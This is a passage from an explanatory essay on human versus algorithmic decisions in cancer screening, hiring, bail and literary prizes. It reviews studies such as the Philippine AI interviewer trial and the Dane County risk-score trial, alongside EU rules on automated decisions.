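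Keeping a radiologist involved creates a different legal problem. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. If a woman whose alert was rejected later develops cancer, there may be a record that the software marked the spot and a radiologist dismissed it. Fear of being sued could push radiologists to accept more alerts than they should, which would increase false positives.

### What women accept

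Only about one in 600 women opted out of MASAI, but that is weak evidence of what women would accept. Those who objected had to say so at their appointment, and those who took part still had at least one radiologist read their scan. In PRAIM, women received information about the AI, but an ethics committee waived the need for their consent. Neither study asked women whether they would let AI clear a scan alone. Asking matters because the people most affected may be warier of AI than everyone else, as welfare claimants were.

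Based on PRAIM's figures, for every 10,000 women screened, automatic clearance would prevent about 65 false alarms and miss about one cancer that radiologists would have found. Some women would accept that, but others would want a doctor to look at their scan regardless. A programme could let women request this when they book. If one in ten did, radiologists would still avoid reading about half of all scans.

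## Job interviews and hiring decisions

It is hard to tell how often hiring decisions are right. Employers can see how the people they hired turned out, but rarely how the people they rejected would have done, because those people go to work for someone else. Radiologists get more feedback on their mistakes, since a cancer they miss usually comes to light eventually.

Hiring involves three tasks: sifting applications, interviewing the promising applicants and choosing whom to hire. People and machines can divide the work differently in each. Sifting is hard mainly because there are so many applications, and it is getting harder now that software can write them. Interviews take staff time and must happen quickly, before applicants accept other jobs. The final choice is the stage that many applicants would most like a person to handle, judging by the surveys in the first section, although sifting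 has already decided the outcome for those rejected at that stage.

AI can also give recruiters more information than a résumé. In an experiment described in *Better Together* (2025), applicants could take a 30–40 minute AI interview, which produced a report on their skills. Recruiters who saw these reports picked people with weaker résumés but stronger skills, as measured by the same AI. This shows that the reports influenced recruiters, but it doesn't show that the AI's assessments were accurate. Only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed the interview, so recruiters who favour people with reports put the rest at a disadvantage, whatever their reasons for not completing it.

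### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested the use of AI to interview job applicants and left the final choice to people. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large US and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The other 13,396 could choose between the two.

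The AI first told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. It used the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
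|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 | 12% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 | 17% |

These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. PSG's recruiters had not expected them. When the researchers asked for forecasts, 61% of recruiters thought the AI's interviews would be worse than their own, and only 13% thought the applicants it interviewed would stay longer.

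More offers could simply mean that recruiters were more lenient towards applicants they had not met, so what happened afterwards is more informative. Among people who started work, about 82% were still there a month later in both groups. The AI interviews therefore produced more hires, who were about as likely to stay. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. (Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the experiment ended.)

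One likely reason is that the AI was more thorough. It covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. Recruiters cut short about 25% of their interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did so in about 7%. However, technical failures spoiled 7% of the AI's interviews.

The experiment also changed who judged the interview. Recruiters assessed the applicants they had interviewed, but someone with only the recording and transcript assessed those the AI had interviewed. Some of the gain may come from separating the interviewer from the assessor. If so, an employer could get that part of the gain without AI by having recruiters review each other's interviews.

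The AI did not make hiring faster. Among successful remote applicants, the median time from first contact to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. Any savings were small. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and that an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier.

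### What the applicants' choice shows

Of the applicants who chose an interviewer, 78% picked the AI. They knew that a person would make the hiring decision either way, so they were choosing only whom to talk to, and the result is not strong evidence that people place little value on human judgement.

Convenience probably explains much of why applicants chose the AI, since it could interview them at any time, including straight away. The way PSG asked may also have mattered. If remote applicants did not respond to the invitation, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Among remote applicants, 82% chose the AI. At PSG's recruitment sites, where human recruiters asked, the share was lower but still a large majority, at 69%.

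Some applicants may have wanted to avoid a human interviewer. In a survey with a 14% response rate, 6.0% of people interviewed by a recruiter said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI. Applicants who chose the AI also had slightly lower test scores, so perhaps weaker candidates expected to be judged less strictly. However, 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it.

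A better test of how much applicants value human judgement would offer human and AI interviewers at the same times and tell some applicants that the AI would also make the hiring decision. If most of those applicants still chose the AI, the preference for a human decision-maker would look weak, at least for this kind of job.

### Whether the results apply to other jobs

These jobs, which pay about $280 to $435 a month, suit an AI interviewer unusually well because the work consists largely of talking to strangers in English, often by phone. A phone interview therefore has candidates do a sample of the work, whereas it would reveal much less about a nurse or a carpenter.

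PSG also always had vacancies, so its recruiters could offer a job to anyone good enough. An employer with one vacancy has to choose the best applicant. If an AI interviewer brought out every applicant's strengths equally, that employer would still make only one offer, and might choose the same person as it would have after human interviews.

Senior candidates also use interviews to decide whether they want the job. Applicants asked the AI fewer questions than they asked human recruiters. This matters little for a standard call-centre job, but it could be a serious drawback when a company is trying to persuade a scientist to move abroad. A month is also a short time to judge a hire, even in an industry where people leave quickly.

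### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Recruiters in the Philippines could weigh the test scores however they liked. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied what happens when managers use that freedom to overrule a test. Their data came from 15 companies that hired for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and software rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone.

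The researchers measured success mainly by how long people stayed. Half left within about 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training, so departures were expensive. The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers separate its effect from general trends. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired someone with a lower rating while a higher-rated applicant went without a job. Each yellow hire counts as one exception for every green applicant left over, and each red hire counts as one for every green or yellow applicant left over. Some managers have more opportunities to make exceptions than others, so the formula is

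*exception rate = exceptions made / the most exceptions possible*

Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs. Each pairing of a hired yellow applicant with a rejected green one counts as an exception. A manager who hires three greens and one yellow rejects two greens, which makes two exceptions. The maximum is 20, from hiring four yellows and rejecting all five greens, so the manager's exception rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

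A manager might make an exception to the test's recommendation because of useful private information, or because of a prejudice or a mistaken hunch, and nobody can tell which from a single hire. If exceptions came mainly from useful information, the managers who made more of them should have had better hires, but their hires left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6% shorter stay. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location one standard deviation above it.

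Some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job at the same company in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red applicant did, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, which could be due to chance. On average, the managers failed this check, which is close to the one Meehl proposed for clinicians who think they have spotted a broken leg.

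### When managers may know better

Some exceptions may still have been justified. An applicant might tell the manager about plans to move away in the spring, which no questionnaire had asked about. In the study, managers who frequently overruled the test did worse than those who did so less, but making an occasional well-founded exception could still be better than making none.

The companies' records also left out job offers, so a green applicant who turned one down looked like one the manager had passed over. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. Managers might also have knowingly accepted shorter stays to get faster workers. Output figures, available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign of this, though the estimates were imprecise.

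The strongest reason for caution is that these employees worked alone on one repetitive task, and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them. Someone choosing a colleague for a small team may know far more about what the team lacks. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that expert reviewers of scientific proposals notice signs of quality that are missing from CVs and other measurable data.

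An employer can find out whether managers should be allowed to overrule a hiring test by letting them do it, having them write down why, and comparing how long those hires stay with how long other hires do. Managers whose exceptions turn out well could keep making them, and the employer could limit how many the other managers make. Occasionally hiring a low-rated applicant at random would also show whether the test is screening out good people.

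### The right to a human decision

European employers generally cannot let a machine alone decide whom to hire, even if it chooses better employees than any manager. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble lists online recruiting without any human intervention as an example of such a decision.

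A fully automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer with 50,000 applications for 20 jobs might argue that automatic sifting is necessary. Consent is a weaker basis, because someone who needs a job is hardly free to refuse. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let applicants contest the decision, give their point of view and have a person step in.

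This right protects people even if they do not invoke it. The EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a general ban on such decisions, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* An employer therefore cannot automate rejections and act only when an applicant complains.

### When a score counts as the decision

The CJEU gave that reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's ability to repay debts. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

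If that argument had succeeded, she could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have because it did not know how the score worked.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. It relied on the German court's description that banks refused applicants with low scores "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. It left the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

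The judgment is about credit agencies, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that sells hiring scores. If employers reject almost everyone who gets a red rating, the rating in effect determines the outcome, even if a manager clicks "reject". The 15 companies that Hoffman and colleagues studied would have a better defence, because their managers often overrode the test.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

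The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which adds duties for the companies that make and use it. Developers must design it so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

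The AI Act requires that somebody be able to oversee an AI hiring system, but it does not require a person to decide each case. An employer could therefore comply with the Act and still violate Article 22 of the GDPR.

These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. One reason was that companies were still waiting for the technical standards they need to comply. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the oversight duty itself is unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates high-risk systems too heavily, complains that the amendment mostly delayed the rules (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

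Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, as PSG's interviewer did. Article 22 has also remained in force, so the delay does not allow employers to automate rejections.

### Why clicking "approve" may not be enough

Suppose software ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads only the top 50. The recruiter chooses among those 50, but the software alone rejects the other 950. If the recruiter were asked to approve those rejections as a batch, a person's name would be on the decision, but the software would still have made it.

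Approving a system's recommendations one at a time may not add much human judgment. A recruiter who gets through 300 an hour spends 12 seconds on each, barely enough to read a name and a score. After the SCHUFA ruling, a court could ask how strongly the outcome depended on the score, even if a recruiter approved it. Under the AI Act, an employer would also struggle to argue that someone with no time to disagree with the system was overseeing it.

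A careful reviewer will usually agree with a good test, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that the review is a sham. Checking what the reviewer could see and do is more useful. Someone who sees only the score cannot discover that the software misread a foreign qualification, just as an official who saw only a yearly income could not have caught Robodebt's mistake. The reviewer needs the application itself, enough time to read it and the authority to reinstate the applicant.

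Hoffman and colleagues' findings suggest that managers who can overrule a hiring test may do so badly. One solution is to let reviewers correct errors and consider facts the software did not have, but not replace its ranking with their own hunches about who would fit in. This would still protect an applicant with an unusual career, whose case matters even if the test works well on average.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which people reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection. This finding is about how applicants felt and doesn't show whether the managers corrected any mistakes. If a company reviews rejections only for show and never reverses them, applicants may feel better treated without having a better chance of a job.

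## Bail decisions: release or detention before trial

Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Even so, they have become a popular test case for automation, because US judges make millions of them a year and much of each decision is a prediction.

### What a bail judge decides

Soon after an arrest, a judge or another court official decides whether to release the defendant or keep them in jail until the case ends. The court decides guilt and any punishment later. The defendant may go home on a promise to return to court, sometimes with conditions such as regular check-ins. The judge may instead demand money as security, and a defendant who cannot pay it stays in jail. Some judges can also order detention outright.

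PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over a fight with his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, while the public defender asked for a "signature bond", which requires no money. The official called it "a close call" and chose the signature bond, as the county's risk score recommended.

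Part of this decision is a prediction of whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. The rest is a judgement about how much risk justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted. If jail prevents the misconduct entirely, detention does more good than harm only when

*p* > *L* / *H*

where *p* is the chance of misconduct after release, *H* is the harm it would do, and *L* is the harm of detention, including the harm to the defendant. A judge who thinks the misconduct would be four times as bad as the detention should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. For a judge who thinks it would be only twice as bad, the threshold is 50%. These two judges could agree on every prediction and still disagree about a third of their cases. An algorithm can estimate *p*, but people have to decide what liberty is worth.

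### Comparing an algorithm with judges when outcomes are missing

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City records to make the prediction. To compare the model with judges, they needed to know what would have happened if it had made the decisions. But it would have released some people whom the judges jailed, and the records cannot show how those people would have behaved if released.

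Jailed defendants might have behaved differently from released defendants with similar records. The judge may have jailed them because of something the records leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. A judge jails 200 of them, and 10% of the other 800 miss court. If the jailed defendants would have missed court at the same rate, releasing them would add 20 missed hearings. If 30% of them would have missed court, releasing them would add 60.

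New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000. As in the MASAI trial, random assignment should make the two groups similar, even in ways the records don't show. The researchers can have the algorithm select the 100 defendants it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 900 and count them as jailed. The remaining 800 match the number the strict judge released, and because they were all actually released, the records show who missed court. If 64 of them did, compared with 80 of the strict judge's 800, the algorithm's choices would have led to 20% fewer missed hearings with the same number of people in jail.

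This comparison shows whether an algorithm is better than a strict judge at choosing which additional people to jail. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the most lenient judges jail, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to try out different assumptions about them.

In simulations where the algorithm's decisions always took effect, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could achieve gains like these while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, although violent crime fell too. The simulations show the potential of full automation, not what judges would do with the algorithm's advice.

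According to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, the judges systematically gave too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Strict judges drew their additional detainees from across the whole range of risk instead of jailing the next-riskiest defendants. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

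Rambachan later analyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the kinds of cases where these mistakes occur gave better results than judges alone. Letting it decide every case was better only under some assumptions about how bad each type of error is.

### Judges who override the score

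Many US courts already give judges a risk score, usually from a much simpler model than Kleinberg's, and let them ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's software added up points for factors such as age and past convictions, and recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it recommended releasing.

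A judge may override a risk score because they generally prefer to release more people, or because they disagree about which defendants are risky. Only the second kind of override can show how accurately the judge assesses risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved if released.

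Some of those low scorers were in jail, so the researchers also relied on the near-random assignment of judges to cases. Suppose judges who release 90% of a group see misconduct from 14% of those they release, and judges who release 95% see it from 15%. Extending the trend suggests a rate of 16% if everyone in the group were released.

Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. As a result, about 750 more released defendants missed court or were arrested again over nearly three and a half years. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The hiring managers who most often overruled a test also got worse results.

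The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for people with similar records, but made better use of information that the score left out. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also relied too much on out-of-state addresses, which are weak predictors of risk, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise had similar backgrounds.

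Estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases each, so a court would struggle to let only those judges override the score. It could instead teach all its judges what the best ones look for, or add that information to the score.

### Why judges follow a recommendation

A score of "5 out of 6" gives a judge information, while a recommendation to release also gives the judge some protection from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two effects using a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.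 Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, the judge can point to the software if a released defendant commits a crime.

Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Whoever writes the recommendations therefore has some influence over how many people go to jail, even if the predictions don't improve judges' decisions. A county that wants fewer people in jail could partly achieve this by changing the score at which the software recommends detention.

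### The randomised trial in Dane County

The strongest evidence on what risk scores do in practice comes from Dane County, where researchers ran a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of first hearings, the commissioner running the hearing received a report from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool. It uses nine factors, covering age, the current charge and criminal history, to score defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and their risk of committing a new crime, and to flag a high risk of violence. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but commissioners could ignore the recommendation.

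An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found little overall effect on decisions, but signs that the tool made them more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) then used 1,891 cases from the trial to check whether the tool made decisions more accurate. Without the tool, commissioners' decisions matched what it would have recommended in 70% of cases. Seeing its recommendations raised that share by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change how often commissioners were wrong.

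Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool's recommendations had taken effect automatically. In cases where commissioners did not see the recommendations, they ordered cash bail 25.2% of the time. Applying the recommendations automatically would have raised that to 36.5%, and the additional orders would have fallen largely on people who would have behaved without them. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioners when given the same facts, though that is weak evidence about current models.

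Whether these harsher decisions are worse depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed hearings, commissioners clearly did better than the tool if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as harmful as giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court. For new violent crimes, the threshold was 0.35. Many people would consider a violent crime far more than three times as bad as an unnecessary bail order, and in that case the data can't show whether the commissioners or the tool did better.

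*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results. The tool changed some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 for risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when commissioners saw the score and 58% when they did not. But almost the same share of all defendants were arrested for a new crime, 28% with the tool and 27% without. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

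Danser and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the scores were poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The mid-Atlantic city had built its software from local data and updated it several times, which may be why its scores worked better.

The other explanation is that cash bail seldom changed what people did. Only about 5% of defendants would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not on bail, so even a perfect algorithm could change the behaviour of only that 5%. A risk score is not designed to find them either. Someone who will miss court with or without bail gets a high score, but demanding $500 from that person achieves nothing. To choose who should pay bail, an algorithm would need to predict how bail would change each defendant's behaviour,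 not how likely they are to misbehave.

These results are consistent with Kleinberg's. The New York simulation replaced judges with a complex model and assumed that the model could keep people in jail, where they could not miss court. Dane County gave commissioners a simpler score as advice about bail, which many defendants could pay. The trial shows that accurate predictions do little good if the available decisions don't affect the outcome.

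### What the algorithm leaves out

Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. A judge might release a single parent with a job despite a slightly higher risk, which would look like a mistake in a comparison that counts only misconduct. This problem would be serious in sentencing, where judges must also consider punishment and deterrence. It is smaller in bail because the law often limits judges to considering the risk of misconduct, which is one reason researchers study bail. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm's gains remained when they allowed for judges' concern about defendants' jobs and marriages. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges' overrides also did badly when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

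A judge could still be right to override an accurate score to serve another aim the law permits, such as keeping a family together. But it would help to write that aim down, so that others can debate it and every defendant can benefit from it, not only those who come before a sympathetic judge.

### Policing and unequal error rates

Arrest records are a flawed measure of crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are more likely than people elsewhere to be arrested for the same behaviour. An algorithm that learns from those arrests will overestimate the residents' risk, and its predictions will look correct when tested against new arrests. Leaving race out of the data does not solve this, because age, address and past arrests can all be correlated with race.

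One response is to train algorithms on convictions, as in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, because a conviction requires much stronger evidence than an arrest. This removes many wrongful arrests from the data but misses crimes that never lead to a conviction. Policing still has some influence on the data, since courts rarely convict anyone the police have not first caught. Missed hearings are a better measure for bail, because the court records them itself. An algorithm that predicted only missed hearings would avoid much of the problem, but judges could not use it to identify dangerous defendants.

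A risk score based on accurate data can still have different error rates for different groups. In this invented example, 60% of people rated high-risk and 10% of people rated low-risk are arrested again in each of two groups. The groups differ only in the overall share of people who are arrested again.

| Per 1,000 people released | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 300 | 200 |
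| Rated high-risk | 400 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk but not arrested again | 160 | 80 |
| Not arrested again | 700 | 800 |
| Share of those not arrested again who were rated high-risk | 23% | 10% |

A rating means the same thing in both groups, but people who would have stayed out of trouble are more than twice as likely to get a high rating if they are in group A. When the groups get into trouble at different overall rates, no score can, except in unusual cases, have both ratings that mean the same thing and equal error rates across the groups. Judges face the same conflict if they predict equally well. But if the difference between the groups comes from policing rather than behaviour, the ratings are wrong as well as unequal, and the 23% includes people who are in jail because of where they live.

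Removing the algorithm would not remove the bias, because judges learn from the same arrest records and have biases of their own. An algorithm's bias is easier to measure and correct than a judge's, but someone has to look for it, and many studies check only whether the same score indicates the same risk in each group.

### When a better prediction still does not justify jail

Risk scores are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools used before trial. Given one defendant who later committed misconduct and one who did not, the tools gave the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring.

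This problem is worse for rare crimes. In the Dane County data, about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If a flag picked out people with three times that risk, 85 of every 100 people flagged would not be arrested for violence. A county that jailed all 100 would detain those 85 to prevent the other 15 from offending. Julia Dressel, who has compared a risk score with laypeople's predictions, argues that courts should not base these decisions on risk at all. "We shouldn't sacrifice anyone's liberty until they've had a fair trial," she told Yale Scientific.

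This is a strong argument against jailing people based on a prediction, but it also applies to judges' predictions, which were worse than the algorithm's in New York. A county can also use an algorithm to jail fewer people. After Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the Public Safety Assessment along with other reforms in 2014, it released more defendants without an increase in missed hearings or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The county already used a different risk score, so the new policies may have contributed more to this result than the new tool.

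Some places have released more people without predicting each person's risk. New York's bail reform, as first enacted, let people arrested for nonviolent crimes go free without bail. Harris County in Texas ended cash bail for most misdemeanours. The share of people arrested for misdemeanours who had to post cash fell from over 85% in 2015 to about 14%, and the share who stayed in jail until their case ended fell from over 60% to about 10%, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*. For minor charges, a simple rule is cheaper than an algorithm and treats everyone alike. Prediction is more useful for serious charges, where few people would support releasing everybody.

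### Whether a hearing before a machine seems fair

People who think a court is unfair may be less willing to obey the law, so a more accurate court could still do harm if the public rejected it. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in which a large sample of people in the US read about a bail, sentencing or consumer arbitration case and rated how fair the procedure was. The cases varied in whether the judge was a person or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand.

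Participants thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. But a hearing raised the fairness ratings of both, so participants did not regard speaking to a machine as pointless. Decisions that were easier to understand also raised ratings. An AI judge that offered a hearing or clearer reasons could seem as fair as a human judge who did not, though this is a less demanding test than comparing the two with identical procedures.

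That comparison is realistic for bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. An AI that listened to the defendant and explained its decision would offer more than these hearings did.

However, the hearing would have to be able to change the decision. The Public Safety Assessment's nine factors don't include anything a defendant says, so a hearing could not change its result. A language model could consider a defendant's account, but someone would need to check whether this improved its decisions or merely rewarded people who speak well.

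Chen and colleagues also found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the preference for human judges than the feeling that a human would understand the defendant or let them have their say. As in the surveys in the first section, much of the preference seems to be trust in human accuracy. But the participants were reading about someone else's case, and people facing jail might feel differently, as welfare claimants did about decisions on their benefits. The National Center for State Courts (2023) suggests that people may accept AI more readily when it only gathers the initial information for a judge.

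### Automatic release, human detention

The lack of a proper hearing harms a wrongly detained defendant much more than a released one. A court could therefore let software release people but require a judge to detain them. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 3,800 defendants went to jail even though the software recommended release, and most of them would have gone free under this arrangement. Pretrial officers there already flag about 8% of cases in which they disagree with the software, nearly always because they favour detention. Those cases could still go to a judge.

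Judges would then hear roughly seven of the city's cases a day instead of 30, leaving them time to question defendants and find out whether they could afford bail. Some of the additional people released would miss court or commit crimes, and a city would have to decide whether the whole group's liberty was worth that. It would also need to test its score on local cases first, because in Dane County a low score was a weak predictor of whether someone would return to court.

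## Literary prizes: choosing a winner

A literary jury never finds out whether it chose the right winner, unlike a court, which eventually learns whether a defendant it released came back for trial. We therefore can't fill in the error term in the first section's cost formula. How much of the work a machine should do depends mainly on the number of entries and on how much people value human judgement.

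A literary prize finds good work among thousands of entries, and it gives the winner standing because named people have staked their reputations on the choice. Software might help with the search, but if it also picked the winner, the award would mean something different, even if the same story won.

In *Prestige, Pleasure, and the Data of Cultural Preference*, English explains standing with two terms from economics. People discover the quality of an "experience good", such as a bottle of wine, by consuming it. They may feel unable to judge the quality of a "credence good", such as health care, even after consuming it, so they rely on experts. Novels are a bit of both. English asked students to rank the novels on a course, once by how much they liked them and once by how great they were. In 2010 the students ranked Joseph Conrad's *Lord Jim* first for greatness and last for enjoyment. They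 knew what they had enjoyed, but their idea of greatness seems to have owed a lot to other people's authority, and prizes supply that kind of authority.

### From 7,806 entries to one winner

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is free to enter and accepts unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words in 13 languages. Readers assess the entries anonymously over several rounds and choose a longlist of 200, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*. A chair and five judges, one from each region of the Commonwealth, cut the longlist to about 25 stories. They then choose five regional winners and one overall winner.

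The prize received 7,806 entries in 2026, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*. If each story is 3,500 words long, it takes 14 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading every entry once would therefore take about 1,820 hours, or a year of full-time work, and each judge would need another 47 hours to read the longlist. If all six judges read every entry instead, they would need almost 11,000 hours between them.

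In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, the foundation's director-general, Farook (2026), wrote that at least seven people had read each winning story. Six judges and one earlier reader would make seven, so a story rejected in the first round may have had only one reader. As in hiring, the sift decides the outcome for most people, because early readers eliminate 97% of entries before any judge sees them.

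Paying readers $20 an hour to read every entry once would cost about $36,000, compared with roughly $20,000 in prize money. This helps explain why many prizes rely on volunteers and ask them to hurry. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) argues that this haste affects which stories succeed. Kejera, whose story reached the shortlist in 2020, reread every winner since 2012 and found that most get to the point within two paragraphs. Hurried readers may prefer such stories because they can judge them quickly. This is one writer's impression, and a prize could test it by giving some of its readers twice as much time.

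### How consistent are human juries?

The Queen Elisabeth Competition, a Belgian contest for classical musicians, draws the order of performance by lot, but the economist Victor Ginsburgh and colleagues found that finalists who played later in the week tended to rank higher. A high rank helped musicians' careers even when it came from a lucky place in the order rather than better playing.

A literary prize can easily reduce this problem by using software to give each judge the longlist in a different random order, so that the same story isn't always read last, when judges are tired.

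Publishers also miss good work. In the 1970s the writer Chuck Ross retyped *Steps*, a novel by Jerzy Kosinski that had won the US National Book Award, and submitted it under another name. Every publisher and agent he sent it to turned it down, including the novel's own publisher. This is only limited evidence about juries, because a publisher may reject a fine novel that it doesn't expect to sell.

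*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measured agreement between readers more carefully. In the study, 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared pairs of human and AI-written excerpts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others. If each excerpt in a pair were equally likely to win, those scores would mean that two trained readers agreed about 70% of the time and two of the other readers about 54%.

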